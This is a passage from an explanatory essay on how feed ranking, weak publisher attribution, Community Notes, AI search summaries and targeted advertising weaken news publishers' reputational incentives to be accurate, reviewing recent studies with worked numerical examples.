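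Real posts from low-quality sources also got more reposts than those from high-quality sources, but only about 16% more, whereas the invented false post in the example got ten times as many as the careful report. When Li and Gao trained their own ranking model and applied the 2023 weights to the matched posts, posts from low-quality sources scored lower on average (3.9) than those from high-quality sources (4.4). On X, posts linking to low-quality sources received about a third as many impressions on average as posts linking to high-quality ones.

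The title of Li and Gao's paper overstates their findings, because low-quality sources were not outperforming mainstream outlets on X. Li and Gao claim that these sources got more exposure than they would have if the formula had required replies, so they are measuring amplification against a ranking that X has never used.

### Why new weights made little difference

Li and Gao built a simulation to compare scoring rules. Their ranking model gave each post a share of exposure according to its score, and simulated users reacted to the posts they saw. They ran the simulation 100 times for each rule, with 2,500 posts from each kind of source, and changed only the scoring rule.

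Halving the reply weight moved exposure towards low-quality sources. Of 2,083 other sets of weights tested, about three quarters also helped low-quality sources. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no statistically significant difference.

Li and Gao explain this by the form of the equation. In any weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, and changing the weights only changes how many likes it takes. They argue that likes and reposts should not substitute for replies, because a like or repost takes one click and often no reading, while somebody who replies has to read the post and write something.

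Substitution by likes and reposts can't be the whole explanation. The simulation included a case where they had zero weight, so they couldn't substitute for anything, and it produced only 6.9% of the shift that Li and Gao got from the rule they recommend.

Their rule keeps the old score and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1:

new score = S / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/k))

R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply the factor changes around that threshold. A post with R far above the threshold keeps nearly all of its score, and one far below loses most of it. With the 2023 weights, the careful report in the example has an R of 0.270 and the false post has an R of 0.135. If θ is 0.2 and k is 0.05, the report keeps 80% of its score, for a final score of 0.245, and the false post keeps 21%, for a final score of 0.077.

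In the simulation, a threshold of 2 reduced low-quality sources' share of exposure by about 8% and raised high-quality sources' share by about 6%. Predicted engagement also rose, so Li and Gao expect that a platform could adopt the rule without hurting its business.

They also tested a version that set the threshold on likes and reposts instead. It too moved exposure away from low-quality sources, but by 12.1 fewer exposures per post than their own rule, which moved 37.8 in the main test. If the two tests are comparable, the version that ignored replies was about two thirds as effective. Much of the benefit may therefore come from penalising posts with little predicted engagement of any kind.

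The rule also left the highest-scoring tenth of posts unchanged, which Li and Gao count as an advantage because it doesn't displace the platform's most engaging posts. But on X, the most-viewed tenth of the posts they had classified received 98% of all impressions. A rumour that spread as widely as the false name in Southport would probably already be near the top, and the rule would leave it there.

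The rule also did not single out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts without seeing how reliable their sources were, and the threshold lowered the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They got a similar result with 851 posts that had Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write and rate. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than comparable posts did. The balance of reactions to a post gives some indication of what kind of outlet it links to, but almost none of whether the post is true.

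The simulation is also much simpler than X's feed. Its ranking model used 18 pieces of information instead of several thousand and predicted four actions. It never retrained on the new results, and no publisher changed what it posted. All the data came from one platform during one election campaign. Li and Gao found that the effect grew when they trained the model on more posts, but only an experiment on a real feed could show how large it would be.

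### Why people engage with things they don't value

Psychology has a long-standing idea that quick reactions and considered ones come from different parts of the mind. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) apply it to feeds in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

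In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, the thoughtful side still wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but each post has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side into looking at the next one. A post that the user wants is worth v, and the time spent on any post would have been worth W elsewhere. On average, the length of a visit and its value to the user are

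number of posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second part of each formula covers the posts the user looks at after wanting to stop. These posts lengthen the visit and reduce its value.

A user for whom v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9 looks at ten posts and gains 5 if the posts have no impulsive pull (p = 0). If p rises to 0.8, she looks at 14 posts but gains only 1. If the platform instead keeps p at zero and finds more interesting posts, so that she wants to see 14 of them, she gains 7. The platform records a visit of 14 posts in both cases. If it raises p from 0.8 to just above 0.83, visiting leaves her worse off and she stops coming, just after the platform's figures peak.

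Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It still fails to do so, because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want. A desire for advertising income could make this mistake worse, but the platform makes it even without that motive. The researchers add that engagement is often a good guide. A host who refills a bowl of salad because guests keep eating it is giving them what they want, and some posts are both hard to resist and worth reading.

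Replies don't reliably reflect careful thought, although Li and Gao assume they do. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values but often replied to posts that clashed with them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but they seemed to have an outsized influence on what X showed next. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies changed what X showed. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts meant to provoke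 anger.

In the example, the careful report did better on replies than the other post, but a post that insults half its readers may get more replies than either.

The users who engage most are also unrepresentative. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site and recruited hundreds of people to use it. Clicks moved a story up the ranking, and in one version a click followed by a "highlight", the site's equivalent of a like, could count for 101 times as much as a click alone. People with extreme political views highlighted more often. When the site rewarded highlights and ranked stories separately for left, centre and right, the most extreme users' favourites rose to the top of their side's list, and less extreme users on that side then clicked on them too.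 The experiment tested the reward and the separate rankings only in combination, and it measured how extreme the stories were, not how accurate they were.

Ranking posts by what people say they want produces a very different feed from ranking by engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with X's. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults also clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first.

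But a feed that matched people's values perfectly could still mislead them, because a reader may sincerely value a false story that flatters her side. Epstein worries about "value echo chambers". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, v is a post's value to the user, and truth adds to it only if the user cares about the truth and can recognise it.

### What platforms can say in reply

A chronological feed gives the most space to the accounts that post most often, and users have to look through all of it to find what interests them. Ranking posts by predicted engagement saves them that search. It can also help a good but unknown reporter, since about half of the candidate posts in X's 2023 system came from accounts the user didn't follow.

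According to Narayanan, companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure it for every post within moments. They may care about income, loyal users or even civic goals, but the software can't use these to choose which post to show a particular person next. He adds that developers know engagement is only a proxy, and that the code for predicting it may be a small part of the whole system.

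Facebook and YouTube also survey some of their users about what they have seen and use the answers in ranking. Surveys can capture considered opinions that clicks don't reflect, but most people never fill one in, so a platform has to guess how the rest would have answered.

Negative feedback is easier to collect. Narayanan welcomed its high weight in the 2023 formula because people can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want, though he would prefer clearer controls. X has also tried to deal with angry replies. Bier said it multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he gave no data.

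Demotion can be more powerful than either. Narayanan simulated a post that would normally reach most of a network. Making each user 10% less likely to see it had hardly any effect, but at 20% its reach fell to a tenth, because too few people were left to pass it on. The exact numbers depend on his simplified network, but the simulation shows that a platform could stop a false story without deleting it, if somebody identified it as false in time.

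A platform could also include accuracy in the score. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) defines a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would find it not misleading. The platform can add a multiple of each post's credibility to its score and sort the posts again. Suppose the careful report has a credibility of 0.9 and the false post has 0.2. With the 2026 weights, any multiple above 0.2 puts the careful report first.

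Bayiz and colleagues expect such a term to encourage news outlets to be more reliable, since they would need credibility to stay visible. That would restore some of the pressure that reputation used to provide. But the ratings are hard to get. Bayiz and colleagues used Community Notes, but most of the posts in their data had fewer than ten notes, so they also used a language model to compare each post with news articles. A new post has no notes when X first decides whom to show it to.

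## Whether readers know who published a story and whether errors are exposed

A false story damages a publisher's reputation only among readers who know who published it and later learn it was false. Feed users see a publisher's stories one at a time, often in somebody else's post, and may hear about an error only if a fact-checker or another user points it out.

### How a feed separates stories from publishers

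A newspaper buyer got every story from the same publisher for one price. Capozza and colleagues point out that the popular items in this bundle could subsidise expensive investigations. The bundle also helped readers keep track of how reliable the publisher was. A reader who knew that the newspaper had got a local planning dispute wrong could be more suspicious of its political coverage the next morning.

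In a feed, a newspaper story appears without the rest of the paper, perhaps between a friend's holiday photographs and a recipe. The platform controls the typeface and picture shape, and uses the same template for a careful newspaper and a fake one. *I Saw the News on Facebook* (Kalogeropoulos and Newman, 2017) reports that Barack Obama was among the many people who complained that news stories all tend to look the same in this setting.

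A post with a link usually shows the publisher's name in small type. A screenshot, like the one of a LinkedIn post in the Southport case, shows only what the person who took it included, and a reader who wants the original has to search for it.

Ranking can encourage people to leave out the source. If a platform ranks posts with links to other sites lower, users get more reach by pasting a story's main claim into the post without a link. Even without a rule against links, a model trained on engagement may learn to give posts with links lower scores, because readers who follow a link leave the feed and may not come back to like or reply to the post.

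Some people now hear the news without seeing a publisher's work. *How social media users get their news* (Gray, 2026) describes a long-running study of Australian social media users, including some who said they avoided the news. These users still came across major events through memes, hot takes, call-outs and comment threads.

A publisher's name was always an imperfect guide to a story. Less than a third of what French online news media produced in 2013 was original reporting, according to research that Capozza and colleagues review, so the outlet a reader remembers may only have repackaged someone else's work. They also review a study of the 100 most-visited American news outlets, in which differences between outlets explained only about a third of the variation in political slant. The rest was between articles from the same outlet. Slant is different from accuracy, but the result suggests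 that readers can easily be wrong about an article even when they know the outlet well.

### A test of readers' memory

Kalogeropoulos and Newman measured how often people know who published the news stories they read. For four weeks in March and April 2017, the polling company YouGov tracked which news stories a panel of British internet users opened on their computers. Panel members who spent at least five seconds on a story answered a survey about it 10 to 48 hours later. The survey gave the headline and asked which site had published the story and how they had found it. 1,609 adults completed 3,128 surveys, and the researchers checked the answers against the tracking data.

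| How the reader reached the story | Named the right publisher | Named the right publisher, if it was their main online news source | Remembered how they found the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from another page on the site | 81% | 92% | 76% |
| Through social media | 47% | 80% | 67% |
| Through a search engine | 37% | 72% | 57% |

People who reached a story through social media were more likely to remember the platform than the publisher. Most of those who couldn't name the publisher said so. The most common wrong guess was the BBC, so it may get some of the blame for other outlets' mistakes.

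Part of the gap between direct visits and social media comes from differences in who uses each route. The story came from the reader's main news source in 62% of direct visits but only 21% of visits from social media. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that if the social media group had contained the same share of loyal readers as the direct group, about 64% of it would have named the right publisher. Loyalty would therefore explain about half of the 34-point gap.

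The other half can't all be attributed to the feed either, since the groups may have differed in other ways. But *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, a journal article based on the same research design, reports that direct visitors were still far more likely to name the right publisher after controlling for demographics and media use. Kalogeropoulos and Newman add that readers' weak loyalty may itself partly result from finding so much news through platforms.

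Publishers can make it easier for readers to notice who published a story. Among readers who came to a story through social media, 69% correctly named the publisher when it was the Guardian and 68% when it was BuzzFeed, but only 27% when it was the Mirror. After a cyber-attack on the National Health Service in May 2017, the Mirror's Facebook post had a generic line of text and a picture of the NHS logo. The Guardian wrote a fuller explanation and put its own logo on the picture.

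The study probably overstates how well people remember publishers they see in feeds, because it counted only stories that people had opened. Among people who came through social media, 30% of those who read no more than the headline or a few lines named the right publisher. People who scroll past a headline without opening the story would probably do worse. The study also left out phones. But people who came through social media named the right publisher more often for political stories (57%) than for celebrity news (31%), and most worries about false news concern politics.

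### Weaker penalties, and weaker rewards for pandering

Suppose a story turns out to be false and everybody who read it finds out. Of every 100 people who read it on a direct visit, 81 know which publisher to blame, compared with 47 of every 100 who came through social media. If the others don't change their opinion of any publisher, the average penalty from social media readers is 47/81, or 58%, of the penalty from direct visitors. For readers who came through search, it is 46%.

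The penalty weakens less among the publisher's most loyal readers. For people reading their main news source, the social media figure is 80/92, or 87%, and losing these readers would probably hurt a publisher most.

Poor attribution also reduces the reward for pandering, because a publisher gains no standing by telling readers what they already believe if they don't know who published the story. In the earlier example of the mayor, honesty brought a greater reward than pandering if the chance of later verification was above about 44%. Poor attribution cuts both rewards to 58% of their original size, so the threshold stays the same.

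Reputation now counts for less against the publisher's other interests. With an 80% chance of verification, honest reporting raises the publisher's expected reputation by 0.059 among direct visitors but by only 0.034 among people who come through social media. If the misleading version also brought in extra clicks worth 0.04 in the same units, honesty would still be the better choice for a publisher whose readers all visit directly, but not for one whose readers all come through social media.

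Poor attribution does the most damage when the false story already attracts more clicks or costs less to report. It may even help when the truth is unlikely to come out. Publishers then gain reputation by telling readers what they want to hear, so an editor who wants to print an unwelcome truth loses less reputation if readers don't notice who published it.

### Readers who misjudge the sources they follow

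Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, asked American Facebook users whether they remembered the last news page they had followed. Seventy percent said no, and only 8% of the rest could name it correctly. These results aren't directly comparable with the British ones, because the Americans may have followed the page months or years earlier, whereas the British readers had seen the story within the previous two days.

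Readers who know a publisher's name may still misjudge its reliability. Braghieri and colleagues asked 3,353 Facebook users to estimate the average reliability of the news pages they followed, and rewarded them for accuracy. They compared the estimates with ratings from NewsGuard, a service that scores outlets on nine criteria, such as whether they source their material properly and separate news from opinion. The correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. For political slant, the correlation was 0.61. Of the people whose pages had low average reliability, 31% thought it was high.

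Most participants said they wanted reliable news. On a scale of 0 to 100, they wanted news that was on average about 15 points more reliable than what they had, roughly the difference between The Huffington Post and The New York Times. In the reputation model, people in this position would change sources as soon as somebody corrected their mistake.

The researchers tested this in an experiment in early 2025. Participants in one group learned how reliable the pages they followed and a selection of others were. By the end, these participants had added an average of 0.09 pages each, and the average reliability of the pages they followed hadn't measurably changed.

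Another group got no reliability scores but saw a list of news pages with buttons to follow or unfollow each one. In this group, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page, but the pages they followed did not become significantly more reliable overall. Only people who got both the scores and the buttons ended up following more reliable pages. The improvement was 0.21 standard deviations, or about 85% of the initial gap between participants with and without a college degree, and it was still there four weeks later.

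The participants were older, more educated and more Democratic than American adults overall, and the list offered no new pages with low reliability. That restriction probably didn't produce the improvement, because choosing pages from the list at random would, if anything, have lowered average reliability. People who learned of a page's poor rating rarely acted on it without a prompt, which is a bigger problem for the reputation argument. If Facebook users are generally this passive, a publisher can stay in their feeds long after they have reason to distrust it.

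### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Readers often can't spot a false story by themselves. Capozza and colleagues describe surveys in which 15,000 Americans saw a true and a fabricated version of a major political story. Of these participants, 47% confidently chose the true version, 3% confidently chose the fabricated one, and the other half weren't sure.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The new system uses the same open-source algorithm as X's Community Notes, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025). Under the old system, a fact-checker's verdict could lead Meta to demote a post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) explains that neither Meta nor X automatically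 reduces the reach of a post with a note.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) note in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* that checking a claim carefully can take days and that there are too few professional fact-checkers to examine every claim. In 2017, more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website. Half of adults, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

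Any user enrolled in X's Community Notes can write a note explaining why a post is misleading. Other enrolled users rate the note before the public can see it. X's software turns the ratings into a helpfulness score. A high score requires agreement between people who have rated notes differently in the past, so praise from one political camp is not enough. X publishes the note under the post if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.4 when Chuai and colleagues collected their data.

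For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed misleading and accurate posts to 1,810 Americans. People on both the left and the right trusted community notes more than simple warning flags, and the explanations in the notes seem to be the main reason.

But most notes never reach the public. X displayed about 10% of them in the period covered by *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), an earlier draft of Chuai and colleagues' study. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 88% of about 30,000 notes on health posts never got enough ratings for a verdict.

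When notes do appear, users share the posts much less. Chuai and colleagues matched posts that had a public note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how often users reposted them before and after the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by an average of 61%. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that notes also reduced likes, replies and views.

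Public notes usually appear after most of a post's reposts have already happened. Posts that eventually got a note received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear. As a result, notes reduced total reposts over those 36 hours by an average of only 15%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Slaughter and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of their paper that very late notes may even draw new attention to old posts.

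The 15% reduction also applies only to posts that got a public note. In the draft's data, these were 36,073 of the 237,677 posts that users had written notes about, or roughly one in seven. Averaged over all 237,677 posts, the reduction would be about 2%. That average understates the system's success, because some of the posts were accurate and needed no note.

Notes also do little to show readers how reliable a publisher is overall. A note appears under one user's post, so if thirty people post screenshots of the same false article, a note on one post doesn't appear on the other twenty-nine. Someone who scrolled past the post in its first hours would have to see it again to learn that it was misleading.

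### Answers without visits

The 37% of search users who named the right publisher had at least opened the article. Many searches now end before the user opens an article, because Google answers them with AI Overviews, summaries a language model writes from other websites' material.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect with 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed the summaries and moved the other results up. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it didn't.

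In a later article, Agarwal and Sen gave a final estimate that the summaries reduced these clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People who saw the summaries didn't report better results or find information more easily. The summaries link to their sources, but those links received only about 8% of all clicks.

The experiment covered every kind of website and didn't test whether people remembered the sources named in a summary. A reader could notice a newspaper's name there without clicking. But when a summary gets something wrong, the reader may not know whether the newspaper or Google made the mistake, which also matters for legal liability. Agarwal and Sen add that publishers lose visits that could have made their brand familiar or turned an occasional reader into a subscriber. The British study suggests that such familiarity helps people remember a publisher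 when they come across it elsewhere.

Publishers can respond by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Capozza and colleagues report a 2026 study by Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, who found that publishers that block crawlers are disproportionately large, factually reliable and politically centrist or left-leaning. The sources left for services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity are therefore less reliable on average. Blocking may protect a publisher's articles, but it also means that more of the answers rely on publishers with less reputation to lose. Opting out of Google's summaries wouldn't necessarily bring readers back, since Google could still show a summary based on other sites.

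Language models could also help readers judge sources. Capozza and colleagues note that a model can rate an article's reliability at almost no cost, although it will reproduce the judgements of whoever supplied its training examples. But credibility labels have had little average effect on what people read. As in the Facebook experiment, people may see a rating and not change their behaviour.

### Do creators have more to lose?

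Reputation may be moving from publishers to individuals. A YouTuber who talks about the news appears in every video, and subscribers chose them by name. Capozza and colleagues report that a growing share of people in the Reuters Institute's surveys follow podcasters, YouTubers and newsletter writers rather than news organisations. A creator whose whole income depends on their own name could have a stronger reason to be careful than a reporter on a large newspaper.

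The British study gives this idea some support, because BuzzFeed's distinctive style made it almost as memorable as the Guardian. But a memorable style isn't evidence of accuracy, and a creator who works alone has no editor to stop a bad story.

Community Notes provide a better test. Everyone who sees a note on X knows whose post was misleading, so the author isn't protected by readers not knowing who wrote it.

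Many authors seem to care whether their errors are exposed. A study reported by the University of Rochester found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a note the public couldn't see. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation* (2026), a press release about the research, attributes this to reputational pressure. Chuai and colleagues also found that public notes nearly doubled the odds of deletion. In their draft, authors deleted about 17% of posts with public notes and 10% of the others.

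Followers seem to care less. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that notes on an account's posts do not break its followers' loyalty. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* cites evidence that a note can even bring an account more likes and followers by drawing attention to it. In Chuai and colleagues' draft, notes also worked less well on popular accounts, cutting later reposts by 56% for accounts with more followers and by 69% for those with fewer.

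Followers may have good reasons to stay after a creator's error is exposed. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, one confirmed error destroys a publisher's reputation, but a real creator may post ten times a day, and one bad post among hundreds is weak evidence about the rest. Some followers may never see the note correcting the post, or may watch mainly for entertainment.

When authors delete posts that X's users have corrected, followers have a harder time noticing a pattern of errors. Deletion stops the false claim from spreading further from that post, but it also removes the correction from public view, so someone who looks through the account later will find neither.

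## How targeted advertising separates income from reputation

American newspapers earned about four fifths of their income from advertising in 2005, their richest year. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) puts their advertising income that year at $49.4 billion and their income from subscriptions and single-copy sales at $10.7 billion. Critics of ranked feeds argue that targeted advertising lets publishers earn money whatever readers think of them, but advertising in itself can't be the problem if newspapers also relied on it.

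### What a print advertiser paid for

A shop that advertised in a newspaper chose which paper to buy space in, often through a professional buyer. These buyers vetted newspapers, magazines and television programmes and chose the ones they trusted, according to *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The price of the space also depended on how many people read the paper, so when a reader cancelled after a scandal, the newspaper lost both subscription and advertising income. In 2005 newspapers earned $4.60 from advertising for every dollar from circulation. If advertising rates followed circulation, losing readers' trust cost newspapers much more than the lost subscriptions alone.

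In practice, the link between advertising income and reputation was looser. Many newspapers had no local rival, so a local car dealer had few other places to advertise, even if the paper had made mistakes. Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) argue in *What do news readers want?* that these local monopolies let newspapers pay for reporting that made little commercial sense. Advertising income also helped newspapers stop being mouthpieces for political parties. The $49 billion therefore partly reflected newspapers' good reputations and partly their lack of local competition.

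### One auction

Online, software usually sells advertising space one view at a time. The figures in this example are invented, and the steps are simplified.

A woman who looked at running shoes on a shop's website yesterday opens an article on a newspaper's website. While the page loads, the newspaper's site offers its advertising space to an exchange, along with the page's address and an identifier for her browser. The exchange passes the offer to programs that bid on behalf of advertisers. The shoe shop's program matches the identifier to her visit and estimates that one in 4,000 people like her will buy shoes because of the advert. Each sale brings in $40 of profit, so showing her the advert is worth one cent, or $10 per thousand views, and the program bids that much. A hotel chain, which knows less about her, bids 0.8 cents. The shoe shop wins, and its advert appears before she starts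 reading.

Ten minutes later she opens a page on a site that copies and exaggerates other people's stories. She is still as likely to buy shoes, so the shop bids one cent again. Before middlemen take their cut, this site earns as much from her as the newspaper did. If the newspaper refuses to sell its ad space for less than 1.2 cents, the shop can wait until she visits a cheaper site.

Real bidders can take some account of the page. An advertiser can exclude sites or buy only from an approved list, and some adverts may work better beside an article that people read slowly. But Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that advertisers learn a lot about the people who see their adverts and "not much about the content on the websites".

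In a feed, the platform runs the auction and puts the advert between posts, so a newspaper whose article kept a reader scrolling may earn nothing from the advert. Platforms also hold far more personal data than newspapers do, and Martin and colleagues write that the resulting advantage in targeting has won platforms most of the digital advertising market.

A publisher's reputation can still affect its advertising income, because people who distrust its site may stay away. But a trusted newspaper finds it harder to charge advertisers extra when they can reach the same readers elsewhere. A ranked feed can also send a site many visitors who have never heard of it.

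### An investigation and a copied story

Suppose a newspaper spends $20,000 on an investigation that draws 100,000 views, while another site spends $50 rewriting a viral story and draws 300,000. Both publishers earn $10 per thousand views. These figures are also invented.

| | Investigation | Copied viral story |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20,000 | $50 |
| Views | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Advertising income | $1,000 | $3,000 |
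| Profit or loss | −$19,000 | +$2,950 |
| Views needed to break even | 2,000,000 | 5,000 |

The main difference between the stories is that checking facts costs money, and advertisers pay the same for a view whether or not the story was checked. The copied story's larger audience isn't decisive, since it would still have made $950 with only 100,000 views. The result is also the same whether the copied story is true or false.

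Print newspapers didn't expect the adverts beside an investigation to pay for it. They hoped the investigation would win or keep readers who bought the whole paper, and a website with subscribers can hope for the same. At $35 a month, 46 people who subscribed for a year because of the investigation would cover the $19,000 loss. That is about one new subscriber for every 2,200 views.

### How newspapers lost their advertising

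By 2022 American newspapers' advertising income had fallen to $9.8 billion, while circulation income had risen slightly to $11.6 billion. Pew Research Center doesn't adjust these figures for inflation, so the real fall in advertising income was larger.

Digital adverts' share of newspapers' advertising income rose from 17% in 2011 to 48% in 2022 because print advertising shrank. If those shares, which come from publicly traded companies, hold for the whole industry, print advertising income fell from about $22 billion to $5 billion, while digital advertising income barely changed, from about $4.6 billion to $4.7 billion.

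Targeted advertising can't explain all of this. Newspapers lost 44% of their advertising income between 2006 and 2009, when Facebook's News Feed was still new and there was a deep recession. They were also losing classified adverts for jobs, flats and used cars to Craigslist, a website where people could post most of these for free.

Craigslist reached different American counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) used these dates to separate its effect from the internet's other effects, and compared newspapers that depended heavily on classified adverts with those that didn't. After Craigslist arrived, local papers cut newsroom and management staff, and editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. Djourelova and colleagues found that the papers then published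 less political news and lost readers, who didn't compensate by getting more news online or from other media. Voting became more partisan, and ideologically extreme candidates gained support. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, an earlier study, found that the newspapers most dependent on classified adverts also raised their subscription prices and lost circulation.

Craigslist carried no news and didn't target its adverts at particular users. It took advertising revenue from newspapers without changing what happened to a newspaper that published something false. Some of the damage that critics blame on targeting may therefore have come from newspapers having less to spend. Lost revenue and a weaker link between income and reputation can also make each other worse, since a newspaper that has dismissed half its editors has fewer people who can stop a bad story.

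### When a platform gains from harmful posts

Platforms have their own reasons to care about what users see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, ask when a platform would profit from showing people posts that make them worse off. In their model, the platform sets the share of harmful posts in the feed without telling anyone, and users decide whether to join and how long to stay. An advertising-funded platform's income is

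p × a × Q,

where p is the price of advertising, a is the amount of it that users see per minute, and Q is the total time that all users spend on the platform.

Harmful posts lower Q by making the platform less pleasant, which drives some users away. But they can also raise Q by keeping the remaining users there longer, as impulsive posts do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The platform gains when the extra time outweighs the loss of users.

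Suppose 1,000 people each spend 30 minutes a day on a platform, for a total of 30,000 minutes. The platform adds harmful posts, 100 people leave, and the other 900 stay for 40 minutes a day each. Total time rises to 36,000 minutes. If the platform shows the same number of ads per minute at the same price, its income rises by 20%, although it has become worse for everybody on it.

A platform funded by subscriptions earns nothing from the extra minutes users spend on it. If harmful posts reduce what each of its 1,000 users would pay from $10 a month to $8, the platform has to cut its price or lose subscribers, so it no longer has an incentive to show those posts.

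A subscription platform can still have an incentive to show harmful posts if people value the platform more when others are active on it. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that harmful posts may then increase what people will pay, because the posts keep other users on the platform for longer. A subscription platform could also profit from harmful posts if its user base is large and doesn't react much to price. Most people join social networks because other people are there, so subscriptions would probably weaken the incentive without removing it.

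The appendix also shows that an advertising-funded platform may promote harmful posts while deleting some of them, because users like to see the rules enforced. Meta's removal of 24,000 posts during the 2024 riots is therefore weak evidence about which posts its ranking favoured.

The model assumes that unpleasant posts can hold people's attention, and an experiment supports this. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube at random for six weeks (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*). One of the researchers, writing in ProMarket, puts the number of participants at 742 and describes toxic posts as rude, disrespectful or hostile (*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). People who saw fewer toxic posts spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts. A separate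 survey experiment suggested that toxic posts make people curious. These findings do not prove that any company chose its ranking because toxic posts hold attention.

Competition between platforms may not help. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform with a smaller rival and finds that users who move to the rival can make things worse, because the platforms may respond by showing more harmful posts. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about advertising using a different model, in which some users overestimate how informative adverts are, and users do better when the platform charges a subscription.

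But subscriptions don't reward a platform for accuracy either, since subscribers may enjoy a false story that flatters their side.

### What readers will pay for

Martin and colleagues studied which news people will pay for, using the records of a daily newspaper in a large American city. They covered 605 million article visits between January 2020 and December 2023. Non-subscribers could read two to four articles in any 30 or 60 days before a paywall stopped them. The newspaper never showed them how many they had left, so among people who read about equally often, chance largely determined which article the paywall blocked. The researchers could therefore estimate what different kinds of story were worth by comparing how often people subscribed to read them.

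Syndicated advice columns drew the most visits, but stories about public health, the economy and local politics were better at getting people to pay. Readers valued the average article by a local news reporter about twice as much as the average article by an entertainment writer. The most popular articles had lower subscription rates, partly because they attracted casual visitors. The most frequent readers were over 100 times as likely to subscribe when they hit the paywall as the most casual ones.

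After people subscribed, they no longer had to ration their reading, and they read about twice as many articles. Public affairs made up a smaller share of what they read, and columns and entertainment a larger share. An editor who looked only at subscribers' clicks would therefore get a poor idea of why they had subscribed.

The researchers then simulated how the newspaper would divide the same number of journalists between subjects. To maximize visits, it would move staff from local news, local events and sport to entertainment, and to maximize subscription income it would do the reverse. In both cases, it would have more health reporters and fewer crime reporters.

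For the more frequent readers, about 95% of a subscription's value came from access to the whole newspaper rather than the article behind the paywall. Selling articles one at a time would have brought in about 61% as much as the newspaper's usual introductory offer. Subscriptions give reputation some of its old importance, because subscribers pay for stories that nobody has written yet and have to trust the publisher to make them worth reading.

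No group of reporters brought in enough digital subscription income to cover an extra colleague's salary. To publish more investigative articles without losing money, the newspaper would need a subsidy starting at roughly $11,000 per article per year and passing $100,000 by the 55th extra article. The study left out any advertising income those reporters brought in. It also covered the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to pay for health news, and it measured what readers would buy, which may differ from what was accurate.

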